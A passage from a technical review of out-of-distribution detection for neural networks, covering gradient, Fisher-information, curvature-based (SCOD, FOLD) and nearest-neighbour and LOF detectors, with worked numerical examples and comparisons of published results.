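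The role of the gradient depends on which layer the features come from. Gu and colleagues describe them as the output of the penultimate layer. If these features go straight into a linear last layer, the sensitivity of a logit to a feature is the weight connecting them. This weight is the same for every input assigned to the same class, so the gradient contains no information about the individual input. The approximation is also exact in that case. However, their timings suggest that the features come from an earlier layer. With the approximation, detection took about twice as long as an ordinary run of the network, and without it, nearly four times as long. Recomputing only a last layer would take almost no time.

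On CIFAR-10, the method has a reported average AUROC of 0.980 and FPR95 of 7.9%, compared with 0.972 and 13.9% for the best rival. The ImageNet comparisons need more caution because the results for the softmax baseline, energy, ReAct and several other rivals are identical to the second decimal place for MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50. Two architectures would not produce the same figures on four datasets, so at least one set of these baselines must be wrong.

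### Gradients of a generative model

The feature-extraction hypothesis has a counterpart in generative models. A generative model's training loss is the negative log-likelihood, which requires no label, so its gradient can be computed without a made-up target. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) start from an analogy with fitting a straight line, where an outlier shifts the line more than an ordinary point does. Likewise, an unfamiliar image should have a long gradient g(x) = ∇_θ log p_θ(x), where θ is the model's weights.

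Long compared with what? Some weights routinely have much larger gradients than others, so ordinary length gives them too much influence. The parameter Fisher information matrix records how large the gradients usually are and how they vary together:

F = E[g(y)g(y)ᵀ], with y drawn from the model itself.

Over the model's own samples, g averages to zero, so F is the covariance of the gradients. The corresponding measure of size is

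g(x)ᵀ F⁻¹ g(x),

which is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the gradient from zero. (For a classifier, the trace of the matching matrix at a single input is ExGrad with squares in place of absolute values, and it can serve as a detection score based on loss curvature.)

Suppose a model has two weights whose gradients vary independently, with typical sizes of 100 and 1. The gradients (100, 1) and (100, 5) have almost the same ordinary length, 100.0 and 100.1. The Fisher measure divides each component by its typical size before squaring and adding, which gives 1 + 1 = 2 for the first gradient and 1 + 25 = 26 for the second. The second gradient scores much higher because its second component is five times the typical size.

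The Glow model in these experiments has about 44 million weights, so the full matrix F would take up about 7,700 terabytes, which is far too large to use. Dauncey and colleagues estimated small parts of F from 1,024 samples and found that diagonal entries were, on average, about five times as large as the others. They therefore treat each layer's part of F as a multiple of the identity matrix. The Fisher measure for a layer is then proportional to the squared length of that layer's gradient.

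This approximation is crude, as they say themselves, because in a layer with thousands of weights, each diagonal entry shares its row with thousands of others that together can easily outweigh it. The stronger argument for working layer by layer is empirical. Gradient lengths differ between layers by orders of magnitude, so a few layers dominate the total. The lengths are also only weakly related unless the layers are close together, so each layer can add information of its own.

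The resulting detector works as follows:

1. Compute the log-likelihood of the input and its gradient with respect to all the weights.
2. For each layer j, record the logarithm of the squared length of its gradient. Call it ℓ_j.
3. Beforehand, compute the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j of ℓ_j on ID images held out of training.
4. Use the negative log-density of independent normal distributions as the detection score. Apart from a constant, it equals ½ Σ_j (ℓ_j − μ_j)² / σ_j².

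Taking logarithms puts all the layers on a comparable scale. The squares in step 4 make the detector two-sided, so it can work even where the original intuition about long gradients is wrong. Like GradPCA, the detector compares a local measurement with a global summary.

### Why the coordinates drop out

Likelihood and the score-curvature ratio both depend on how we represent the data. Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness. This changed the log-likelihood by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, depending on the image, while the well-known gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is only about 1.07.

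A smooth, reversible change of description T can change an image's density, but it doesn't change the gradient of the log-density with respect to the weights θ. The change divides the density by |det ∂T/∂x|, which depends on the image but not on the weights. Taking the log turns this factor into a separate term, whose derivative with respect to θ is zero.

The result holds for one model expressed in two ways. A network trained from scratch on hue and brightness could learn different weights and have different gradients. The layer-wise lengths also depend somewhat on how the weights are scaled, unlike the full Fisher measure. Rescaling a whole layer doesn't affect the outcome, because it shifts ℓ_j and μ_j by the same amount, but rescaling individual weights within a layer can.

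### Results on generative models

Dauncey and colleagues compared their detector with the typicality test on five datasets, training on each in turn and testing on the other four. The datasets include GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, and ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet reduced to 32×32 pixels. For diffusion models, computing the full likelihood and its gradient would take about a minute per image, so they used only the final denoising step. The table gives some of the AUROCs for single images.

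| Model | Training data | OOD data | Typicality | Layer-wise gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.860 | 0.875 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.368 | 0.516 |
| Glow | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Glow | GTSRB | SVHN | 0.347 | 0.986 |
| Glow | ImageNet32 | CelebA | 0.286 | 0.300 |
| Diffusion | CelebA | SVHN | 0.936 | 0.990 |
| Diffusion | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.901 | 0.557 |
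| Diffusion | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.341 | 0.566 |

With Glow, layer-wise gradients did better than typicality on 17 of the 20 dataset pairs, and the average AUROC rose from 0.726 to 0.852. With diffusion models, neither method was consistently better, and gradients did much worse than typicality on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that gradients work better with Glow because it has more layers to measure, 1,353 compared with 276 in the diffusion model. Using a single denoising step may also matter, because it captures only part of the diffusion model's likelihood.

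Both methods struggled with diverse training data. Dauncey and colleagues question whether a detector without labels should separate such datasets, since there is no clear semantic boundary between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32. That is reasonable for those two, but it doesn't justify the AUROC of 0.300 on CelebA, which means that the detector usually scored celebrity portraits as more familiar than ImageNet's own images.

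Batches of five images from the same source were much easier to classify than single images. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CelebA, the gradient method's AUROC rose from 0.516 to 0.953, while typicality remained below chance at 0.474. Both detectors performed badly with a variational autoencoder that generated poor images, so Dauncey and colleagues concluded that detection depends mainly on how well the model has captured its training data.

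## Is the loss more sharply curved at unfamiliar inputs?

Loss curvature is the rate at which the loss gradient changes as the weights change. Some detectors sum the curvature over the whole training set to find which weight changes the training data rule out, then estimate how much the remaining changes would affect the output for a new input. Others measure the curvature at the new input alone, on the assumption that it is larger for unfamiliar inputs.

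### Which weight changes the data rule out

Training ends with one setting of the weights, but many nearby settings would fit the training data almost as well. If those settings give different answers for an input, the data don't determine the answer. The Laplace approximation, which David MacKay applied to neural networks in 1992, describes the plausible settings with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights.

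At the end of training the gradient is close to zero, so changing the weights by a small vector δ raises the total training loss by about ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian of that loss. A change in a sharply curved direction makes the fit much worse, so the data rule it out. A change in a flat direction costs almost nothing. The Gaussian therefore has covariance

V = (H + τI)⁻¹,

where τ, the prior precision, limits the variance in directions where the loss is flat.

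Suppose a model predicts a number as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and all 100 training examples have x₁ = ±1 and x₂ = 0. With half the squared error as the loss, H = diag(100, 0). If τ = 1, then V = diag(1/101, 1), so the data determine w₁ closely but do not constrain w₂. The variance of the prediction at x is xᵀVx, which is about 0.01 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1). The second input is unfamiliar because its prediction depends on w₂.

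### SCOD: a Mahalanobis distance for gradients

For a network with 7 million weights, H has about 48 trillion entries. Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid computing it in full. Their detector, SCOD, replaces the Hessian with a Fisher information matrix, which for a single input x to a classifier is

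F_x = Σ_y p_y g_y g_yᵀ.

Here g_y is the gradient of log p_y with respect to the weights. The sum runs over all possible labels and weights each one by the network's own probability, so it doesn't need the true label. For a well-trained network, the average of F_x over the training set, F_D, is close to the average Hessian. SCOD then works as follows:

1. For each training input, run the network and backpropagate once per output to get the factors of F_x.
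2. Multiply these factors by random matrices and add the result to a running total, called a sketch. The sketch is far smaller than F_D but preserves its main directions.
3. After one pass through the data, use the sketch to estimate the k largest eigenvalues λ_i of F_D and their eigenvectors u_i. These are the weight directions that most affect the network's predictions on the training data.
4. For a new input, compute the factors of F_x in the same way.
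5. Use tr(F_x V) as the detection score. Up to a constant, this is the expected change in the network's prediction, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, when the weights vary according to the Laplace approximation.

Substituting the definition of F_x, and leaving out constant factors, gives

tr(F_x V) = Σ_y p_y · g_yᵀ (M F_D + τI)⁻¹ g_y,

where M is the number of training inputs. Each term contains the squared Mahalanobis distance of a gradient from zero, with F_D as the covariance, much like the Fisher measure from which Dauncey and colleagues started. Adding τI keeps the inverse finite. SCOD is therefore a Mahalanobis detector that uses parameter gradients in place of feature vectors and averages over the labels the network considers possible. Like GradPCA, it compares a local measurement with a single summary of all the training data.

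Written with the eigenvectors, the distance for one gradient g is

(1/τ) [‖g‖² − Σ_i (Mλ_i / (Mλ_i + τ)) (u_i · g)²].

Where Mλ_i is much larger than τ, the fraction is close to 1, so the formula removes almost all of that direction's contribution. SCOD's value is therefore roughly the squared length of the part of the gradient outside the familiar directions, divided by τ. In the earlier GradPCA example, the gradient (3, 4, 12) has a component of length 12 outside the familiar plane, so SCOD's value would be about 144/τ. Multiplying the gradient by ten would make SCOD's value 100 times larger but leave GradPCA's cosine unchanged. Keeping only k eigenvectors omits some of the subtracted terms, so this approximation can only overestimate the uncertainty, which is the safer error.

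SCOD did well on regression tasks, where a network's output usually includes no estimate of uncertainty. For a network trained to rate red wines and tested on white wines, SCOD reached an AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.870 for an ensemble of five separately trained networks. It took 1.2 milliseconds per input, while a Laplace method that draws random weights and reruns the network took 6.2.

SCOD had more trouble with image classification. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and Tiny ImageNet as the OOD data, SCOD applied to a whole network had an AUROC above 0.9 but did worse than the entropy of the softmax output, which doesn't use curvature. It did better when Sharma and colleagues restricted it to the last 15% of the layers. They suspect that the early layers contain generic features that suit most photographs. Memory also limited the sketch to 12 directions for the whole network, compared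 with 30 for the last layers. When they fixed the size of the sketch and varied only the layers, an intermediate number of layers worked best for detecting SVHN and Tiny ImageNet. The final layer alone worked best for detecting CIFAR-10 classes left out of the sketch, although the network had trained on those classes.

### Replacing the training-set curvature with a constant

The Laplace approximation gets its information about the training data from H. *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2023) removes H from the covariance, leaving V = I/τ. The method applies only to the last layer, where the logit for class k is w_k · h, the product of the class's weight vector and the feature vector. Every logit then has variance ‖h‖²/τ, which depends on the length of h but not its direction. Averaging the softmax over logits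 with this variance makes predictions less confident.

This simplified version was at least as good as the best of three curvature-based versions in five of six comparisons. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.900 for near-OOD data and 0.925 for far-OOD data, compared with 0.895 and 0.921 for the best of those three. The exception was near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100 (0.815 against 0.817). A version that never computed the curvature, even to choose τ, did better on CIFAR-10, at 0.906 and 0.932. But on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the largest softmax probability detected both near-OOD and far-OOD data better than all the last-layer Laplace methods.

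These differences are small compared with the effect of τ. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, raising τ from 1 to 7 lowered the near-OOD AUROC from 0.903 to 0.888, so part of the simplified version's advantage may come from how each version sets τ.

Zhdanov and colleagues explain this differently. Most of the training-set curvature lies in a few directions, and they argue that this pattern fits the data poorly when the classes are easy to tell apart. They trained one network on five dissimilar CIFAR-100 classes, then trained others, replacing more of those classes with kinds of tree each time. The curvature-based version overtook the simplified one as the classes became more alike. Training for flatter minima also helped the curvature-based version, which reached 0.919 on near-OOD data and 0.939 on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10. The curvature of the last layer can therefore be useful, but on ordinary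 networks it adds little information beyond the length of h and the predicted probabilities.

### Measuring curvature at the input

Measuring curvature at the input itself requires no summary of the training set. Park and colleagues measured the Hessian of the loss with respect to all the weights in ResNet classifiers trained on four datasets. The table gives the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, with the loss averaged over each dataset.

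| Training data | ID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 203 | 1,228 | 3,417 |
| CIFAR-100 | 317 | 682 | 2,348 |
| ImageNet-200 | 549 | 942 | 1,627 |
| ImageNet | 702 | 1,171 | 1,972 |

(The published summary gives 1,148 for far-OOD data on ImageNet-200, but that average leaves out iNaturalist, one of the three far-OOD sets. The table includes it.)

The trace also rises for unfamiliar inputs. On ImageNet it was 26,834 for ID data, 46,543 for near-OOD data and 61,296 for far-OOD data. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 10,578 for ID data to 25,447 for near-OOD data, but was only slightly higher for far-OOD data, at 26,034. On CIFAR-10, the trace was slightly lower for Places, a far-OOD set of scenes (20,936), than for Tiny ImageNet, a near-OOD set (21,363).

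The two measures differ partly because of the averaging. The trace of an average Hessian is the average of the traces for individual inputs, but its largest eigenvalue is high only if the loss curves sharply in the same direction at many inputs, which is more likely when the inputs resemble one another. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the largest eigenvalue was 6,978 for the house numbers in SVHN and 1,710 for the more varied scenes in Places. The steep rise in the table may therefore partly reflect how uniform some OOD sets are, and that uniformity doesn't help determine whether a single input is OOD.

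Park and colleagues estimated the trace for each input using Hutchinson's method, which relies on random vectors, and plotted the distribution. On CIFAR-10, the values for ID images were concentrated near zero, while those for OOD images were larger and more spread out. On CIFAR-100, the OOD distributions had two distinct peaks.

### Which loss, and which labels?

An OOD image has no correct label, so it matters which loss these measurements differentiate. Park and colleagues do not specify the loss or the labels used for the measurements over all the weights. Their detector uses

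L = log Σ_k exp(z_k),

where z_k is the logit for class k. This is the energy, which needs no label. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, equals L − z_y for an input with label y.

For either loss, the Hessian with respect to the weights is

Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σ_k r_k ∇²z_k,

where J holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and r_k is the derivative of the loss with respect to z_k. Only r_k depends on the label. In a ResNet that is no longer training, each logit is a piecewise linear function of any one weight when the others stay fixed. The matrices ∇²z_k therefore have zeros on their diagonals, and the second term adds nothing to the trace. The trace is the same for every label, and the same for energy as for cross-entropy.

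Labels can't fully explain why the largest eigenvalue is higher on OOD data. It can depend on the label, so an arbitrary label on an OOD image could inflate it. But the same pattern appears in the Hessian with respect to the feature vector, and that Hessian doesn't depend on the label. On CIFAR-10, its largest eigenvalue was 0.036 for ID data, 0.263 for near-OOD data and 0.442 for far-OOD data.

### FOLD and the spread of the class weights

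FOLD, the detector that Park and colleagues propose, uses the Hessian with respect to the feature vector, which has a simple formula.

The gradient of L with respect to the logits is p, and its Hessian is diag(p) − ppᵀ. Since z_k = w_k · h + b_k, the chain rule gives the Hessian with respect to h as

Σ_k p_k w_k w_kᵀ − (Σ_k p_k w_k)(Σ_k p_k w_k)ᵀ.

The logits are linear in h, so there is no second term. This matrix is the covariance of the class weight vectors when we draw a class at random according to the network's prediction. Its trace is

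Σ_k p_k ‖w_k‖² − ‖Σ_k p_k w_k‖²,

which is also half the expected squared distance between the weight vectors of two classes drawn independently from the prediction.

If the weight vectors are orthogonal and all have length a, the trace becomes a²(1 − Σ_k p_k²). Only the expression in brackets then varies between inputs. It measures softmax uncertainty and is the same as ExGrad's output term. The trace has the same form, with a different constant in place of a², whenever all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart.

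In a real network, some classes have more similar weights than others. Suppose the squared distance between the weight vectors is 1 for cat and dog, and 4 for cat and truck. An image that the network rates as half cat and half dog has a trace of 0.25, while one rated half cat and half truck has a trace of 1. Softmax uncertainty is 0.5 in both cases. FOLD therefore treats an even split between dissimilar classes as stronger evidence that the input is unfamiliar. This makes sense because ordinary photographs are more often ambiguous between similar classes.

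Park and colleagues tested how much this adds by comparing the feature Hessian with the Hessian with respect to the logits, whose trace is exactly 1 − Σ_k p_k². They report an average AUROC of 0.868 for the feature Hessian and 0.860 for the logit Hessian, although the four results they list for each average 0.872 and 0.861. The two were practically equal on CIFAR-10, at 0.925, and the feature Hessian was ahead by 0.007 on CIFAR-100, 0.023 on ImageNet-200 and 0.016 on ImageNet. Most of FOLD's performance therefore comes from softmax uncertainty, and the distances between classes help more when there are many classes.

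### Confident mistakes have little curvature

When the network gives nearly all the probability to one class, the trace is close to zero, even if the input is unfamiliar. With orthogonal weights of length 1, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for two classes give a trace of 0.02, while equal probabilities give 0.5. FOLD therefore scores an OOD input as familiar when the network's prediction is confident, and so does the softmax baseline.

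The trace over all the weights follows the same formula, with ∇z_k, the gradient of each logit with respect to the weights, in place of w_k. These gradients vary between inputs, so this trace contains more information than the predicted probabilities, but it has the same weakness of falling to zero as one probability approaches 1. This may be why the OOD traces on CIFAR-100 have two peaks, one for images the network classifies with low confidence and another for images it classifies with high confidence.

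Without modification, FOLD also cannot detect changes to the feature vector that leave the logits unchanged. In a ten-class network with 512 features, the feature vector can move within a subspace of at least 502 dimensions without affecting the logits, and therefore without affecting the curvature.

### How much of the feature length to keep

Multiplying a feature vector by a constant greater than 1 magnifies the logits (apart from their biases) and usually makes the prediction more confident. The curvature can then vanish just because the vector is long. Park and colleagues reduce this effect by replacing h with

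h / ‖h‖^α,

where α lies between 0 and 1. This is partial normalisation, and it has roughly the effect of dividing the logits by ‖h‖^α before applying the softmax.

Suppose ‖h‖ = 20 and the logits are 10, 5 and 0. Without normalisation, the softmax uncertainty is 0.013. With α = 0.2 it is 0.12, and with α = 1 it is 0.65, close to the maximum of 0.67 for three classes. Normalisation also makes FOLD sensitive to some changes in h that would otherwise not affect it, but only through their effect on ‖h‖.

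The right amount of normalisation depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, FOLD's AUROC rose from 0.897 without normalisation to 0.925 with α = 1. On ImageNet-200, the best partial normalisation raised it from 0.878 to 0.887, but full normalisation cut it to 0.622, with an FPR95 of 89%.

Park and colleagues attribute this collapse to losing information about length, which they believe matters more in datasets with varied classes. But the largest softmax probability scored 0.877 on ImageNet-200 with full normalisation and 0.874 without it, so the direction of h is still enough to detect most of the OOD images. The form of the detection score probably also contributes to the collapse. With 200 classes and very small logits, the softmax is nearly uniform for every input. FOLD's trace then mostly reflects small differences summed over all 200 classes, while the largest probability still depends mainly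 on the leading class. Energy also sums over all classes, and its AUROC fell from 0.875 to 0.649.

For FOLD's main results, Park and colleagues chose α using a separate set of OOD images. A variant called AutoFOLD needs only labelled ID images. For each held-out image, it sets the logit of the correct class to minus infinity and recomputes the detection score, as if the network had never learned that class. It then chooses the α that best separates the original scores from the recomputed ones.

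AutoFOLD matched FOLD on CIFAR-10 and nearly matched it on ImageNet-200. Its AUROC was lower on CIFAR-100 (0.798 against 0.819) and ImageNet (0.844 against 0.857). AutoFOLD is limited because masking a logit doesn't change the length of the feature vector. The masked images therefore can't show whether real OOD inputs tend to have shorter feature vectors, and α should depend partly on that length.

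### What the theorem assumes

Park and colleagues also prove that the average trace is at least as large for OOD data as for ID data in a simple case. There are two classes, whose feature vectors follow Gaussians with means μ and −μ and the same covariance S. The OOD feature vectors follow the same Gaussians after a rotation R and a scaling c, so their means are cRμ and −cRμ. The theorem requires that

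c |μᵀS⁻¹Rμ| ≤ μᵀS⁻¹μ.

The best linear classifier has weights proportional to S⁻¹μ. If we set them equal to S⁻¹μ, the logit is z = hᵀS⁻¹μ. The right-hand side of the condition is then the average logit for the first ID class, and the left-hand side is the absolute value of the average logit for the corresponding OOD group. The logits have the same spread in both groups. The trace is ‖w‖² p(1 − p), which is largest at z = 0, where the classifier gives both classes equal probability, and falls as z moves away from 0. The condition therefore requires the OOD logits to be centred at least as close to the decision boundary as the ID logits. In effect, the theorem assumes that the classifier is less confident on unfamiliar inputs and concludes that the curvature there is higher.

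The assumption can fail. Let S be the identity matrix and μ = (2, 0). At the ID mean, the logit is 4 and the trace is 0.07. Rotating the mean by 90 degrees gives a logit of 0 and a trace of 1, as the theorem predicts. But doubling the mean without rotating it gives a logit of 8 and a trace of 0.001, so the loss is flatter at these OOD inputs even though they lie twice as far from the centre as the ID data.

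Park and colleagues describe the theorem as intuition rather than a guarantee. It covers only two classes and leaves out partial normalisation. It is also about averages, so many individual OOD inputs can have less curvature than a typical ID input even when the theorem's condition holds.

### The length of h can work against the uncertainty

The Fisher matrix at a single input gives another curvature-based detector. With respect to the last layer's weights, the gradient of log p_y is the table of products of h with e_y − p, where e_y has a 1 for class y and zeros elsewhere. Its squared length is ‖h‖² ‖e_y − p‖². Averaging over labels drawn from the network's prediction gives

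Σ_y p_y ‖e_y − p‖² = Σ_y p_y (1 − 2p_y + Σ_k p_k²) = 1 − Σ_k p_k²,

so the trace of the Fisher matrix is

‖h‖² (1 − Σ_k p_k²).

SCOD would give the same result, up to a constant, if we limited it to the last layer and replaced the training-set covariance with the identity. This result is also the trace of the loss's Hessian with respect to the last-layer weights, whatever the label.

*Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) uses this trace to measure how much the network's prediction changes when its weights change slightly, and finds that the trace is higher for OOD inputs. The title refers to the Fisher–Rao metric, which uses the Fisher matrix to measure distances between probability distributions.

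The trace has the same weakness as ExGrad because both multiply feature length by output uncertainty. OOD inputs tend to have greater uncertainty, which raises the trace, but shorter feature vectors, which lower it. Suppose an ID input has ‖h‖ = 30 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while an OOD input has ‖h‖ = 15 and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The traces are 900 × 0.18 = 162 and 225 × 0.48 = 108, so the ID input looks less familiar even though the network is more confident about it. Because the trace is a product, a confident prediction also brings it close to zero, however unusual the feature vector is.

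Nguyen and colleagues therefore turn to an additive score. They treat the signals as separate sources of sensitivity on a product manifold, a space built by combining simpler ones, in which squared distances add up. A summary of *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks* on the website Paper Notes lists three signals:

- the uncertainty of the prediction, measured along the main directions in which predictions vary on ID data
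- the squared length of the part of h that lies in the directions that best separate the training classes
- the squared length of the rest of h

The weights on the second and third signals give each the same variance on ID data as the first, so setting them requires no OOD examples. This rule sets each weight's size but not its sign. If familiar inputs have longer projections onto the class-separating directions, the second signal has to count as evidence of familiarity, and adding up sensitivities doesn't explain why. Finding these directions also requires class labels and statistics from the whole training set, so the final detector is no longer purely local.

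For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the same summary gives the plain trace an average AUROC of 0.902 over four OOD sets, below the 0.923 for energy. Restricting the product to the chosen directions raises the average to 0.911, and the additive score averages 0.936. ViM, an earlier detector that adds a measure of the unexplained part of h to the evidence from the logits, averages 0.938.

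The improvement from 0.911 to 0.936 comes from two changes: the additive score replaces multiplication with addition, and it includes the part of h outside the class-separating directions, which the restricted product leaves out. That part can reveal an unusual feature vector even when the network's prediction is confident.

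## How do nearest-neighbour methods estimate local density?

Nearest-neighbour detectors compare a new feature vector directly with the stored training vectors. They don't use the network's prediction, so they can flag an unusual feature vector even when the prediction is confident.

### From a distance to a density

Let r be the distance from an input x to its k-th nearest training point. A ball of radius r around x then contains k of the n training points, so it holds roughly k/n of the probability. Dividing by the ball's volume gives an estimate of the density:

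p̂(x) = k / (n c_d r^d),

where d is the number of dimensions and c_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. With 1,000 points in a plane and k = 10, a distance of 0.5 gives an estimated density of 0.01/0.785 ≈ 0.013, and a distance of 1 gives a quarter of that. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), which uses the estimate to find inputs that a network misclassifies, points out that the radius adapts by itself, shrinking in dense regions and growing in sparse ones.

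r alone is enough for detection because the other quantities in the estimate are the same for every input. The estimate therefore falls whenever r rises, so ranking inputs by r gives the same AUROC as ranking them by estimated density. Using r also avoids the extreme values that density estimates can take. In 512 dimensions, increasing r by 10% divides the estimate by 1.1^512, or about 10^21.

The estimate approaches the true density as n grows, provided that k also grows but k/n shrinks to zero. *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation* (Zhao and Lai, 2020) notes that the error is relatively large near the edge of the support when the support's shape is unknown. A ball centred near the edge lies partly outside the support, where there are no data, so the estimate is too low. Ordinary inputs near the edge then look more anomalous than they are.

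### The deep nearest-neighbour detector

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied this idea to the features of deep classifiers:

1. Run every training input through the network and take its feature vector just before the last layer.
2. Divide each vector by its length, and store the results.
3. For a new input, compute the normalised feature vector in the same way and measure its Euclidean distance to the stored vectors.
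4. Use the distance to the k-th nearest as the detection score.
5. Flag the input if this distance exceeds a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs.

Some later papers, such as *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), use cosine distance instead. This gives the same ranking, because the squared Euclidean distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold by sorting the k-th-neighbour distances of the stored points. Held-out ID inputs are safer if the network has packed its training examples more tightly than new ones.

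Normalisation (step 2) matters because ID inputs tend to have longer feature vectors than OOD inputs, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Suppose an ID image has a feature vector of length 40, at 45 degrees to a stored vector of length 30. The distance between them is 28.3. An OOD image with a vector of length 10, at 60 degrees to the same stored vector, is 26.5 away. After normalisation the distances are 0.77 and 1.00, so the ID image is closer. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues found that without normalisation, the detector missed nearly every OOD image.

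They also prove that thresholding r is equivalent to an estimated Bayes classifier, the rule that would be optimal if the estimated densities were correct. The proof assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the region where the ID density is low, so the probability that an input is ID depends only on the ID density, and thresholding r is enough. Real OOD inputs can violate this assumption by falling in dense regions, as the dogs did in the classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks.

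### The 2022 result on ImageNet

The main comparison used a ResNet-50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls feature vectors of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. On this network, the nearest-neighbour detector had an average FPR95 of 38.5%, 24.77 percentage points lower than SSD+, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. The table gives FPR95 in per cent and includes results for the same architecture with ordinary training.

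| Training | Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Energy | 55.7 | 59.3 | 64.9 | 53.7 | 58.4 |
| Ordinary | Mahalanobis | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 55.8 | 87.4 |
| Ordinary | Nearest neighbours | 59.8 | 68.9 | 78.2 | 10.9 | 54.7 |
| Contrastive | Mahalanobis (SSD+) | 57.2 | 78.2 | 81.2 | 36.4 | 63.2 |
| Contrastive | Nearest neighbours | 30.2 | 49.0 | 59.2 | 15.6 | 38.5 |

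Contrastive training accounts for much of the low figure. With ordinary training, the nearest-neighbour method beat the energy score on average only because of its result on Textures, and it did worse on the other three datasets.

Sun and colleagues attribute nearest neighbours' advantage over the Mahalanobis detector to that detector's assumption that each class has a Gaussian distribution. Their feature vectors failed a statistical test of this assumption. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, nearest neighbours had the lower average FPR95 (29.2% against 37.9%), but the Mahalanobis detector did better on three of the five OOD sets, including SVHN (9.2% against 28.0%).

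### The Local Outlier Factor

A single threshold on r works poorly when some clusters are much tighter than others, because a distance that is normal in a loose cluster may be abnormally large near a tight one. To correct for this, *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) introduced the Local Outlier Factor, which compares the density at a point with the density at its neighbours.

Call the distance from a training point o to its own k-th nearest neighbour its k-distance. The reachability distance from a point p to o is

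reach(p, o) = max{k-distance(o), d(p, o)},

where d(p, o) is the ordinary distance. Using the larger of the two reduces the effect of chance when p happens to lie very close to o. The local density of p is then 1 divided by its average reachability distance to its k nearest neighbours, and

LOF(p) = (average local density of p's neighbours) / (local density of p).

A value near 1 means that p is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a larger value means that it is more isolated.

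For example, suppose k = 2 and the training data form a tight cluster at 0, 1, 2, …, 6 and a loose one at 100, 110, 120, …, 160. Input A is at 10, outside the tight cluster, and input B is at 134, in the middle of the loose one.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest training points | 6 and 5 | 130 and 140 |
| Distance to the second nearest | 5 | 6 |
| Average reachability distance | (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5 | (10 + 10)/2 = 10 |
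| Local density | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Average local density of neighbours | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| LOF | 3.0 | 1.0 |

B scores as more anomalous than A on plain distance, so any threshold that flags A also flags B. LOF correctly ranks A as more anomalous. Breunig and colleagues prove that the LOF score stays close to 1 for points deep inside any cluster with fairly even spacing, whether the cluster is tight or loose.

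The ratio discards absolute density, though. An input at 170, just beyond the loose cluster, is 20 away from its second neighbour but has an LOF of only 1.33. An unfamiliar input that lands among a few scattered training examples could also go undetected, because its neighbours are isolated too.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses a different relative measure, computed on the logits. It finds the k-th-neighbour distance within each class, takes the smallest, and subtracts the average for the remaining classes, because a familiar input should be close to one class and far from the others.

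### Is LOF better than the Mahalanobis distance?

*Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2021) argues for the local outlier factor (LOF) because a covariance matrix is hard to estimate in high dimensions. The last layers of a ResNet-101 produce 1,024 or 2,048 features, but there may be only about 1,000 training examples per class. In a simulation with Gaussian clusters, 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 points per class, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 0.5, while LOF's was above 0.8.

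The simulation's results reflect the shortage of data more than the Mahalanobis distance itself. The true distributions were Gaussian, as the detector assumes, but the covariance was estimated from about as many points as dimensions. Such an estimate is singular or nearly singular, so its inverse is unreliable.

On real networks, Szyc and colleagues replaced the Mahalanobis distance with LOF (k = 20) in an existing design that combines measurements from several layers. They also tried a separate LOF model for each class, with cosine distance. For a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.905 with Mahalanobis, 0.924 with LOF and 0.932 with per-class LOF. With ImageNet as the ID data and classes from an older ImageNet release as the OOD data, the AUROCs were 0.937, 0.942 and 0.923, in the same order. On the easier dataset pairs, Mahalanobis and LOF both exceeded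 0.99.

These gains are small, and most of the ImageNet tests used only the first 50 classes as ID data. Both detectors also used OOD examples to weight the layers. A simpler LOF detector that uses only the last layer needs no OOD examples, and Szyc and colleagues recommend it for the easier problems.

Sun and colleagues found the opposite. On their contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network, LOF with k = 50 had an average FPR95 of 40.1%, compared with 16.5% for SSD+ and 11.1% for plain nearest-neighbour distance. One possible reason is that contrastive training already gives the classes similar densities, leaving LOF little to correct.

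### Using neighbours in place of a batch

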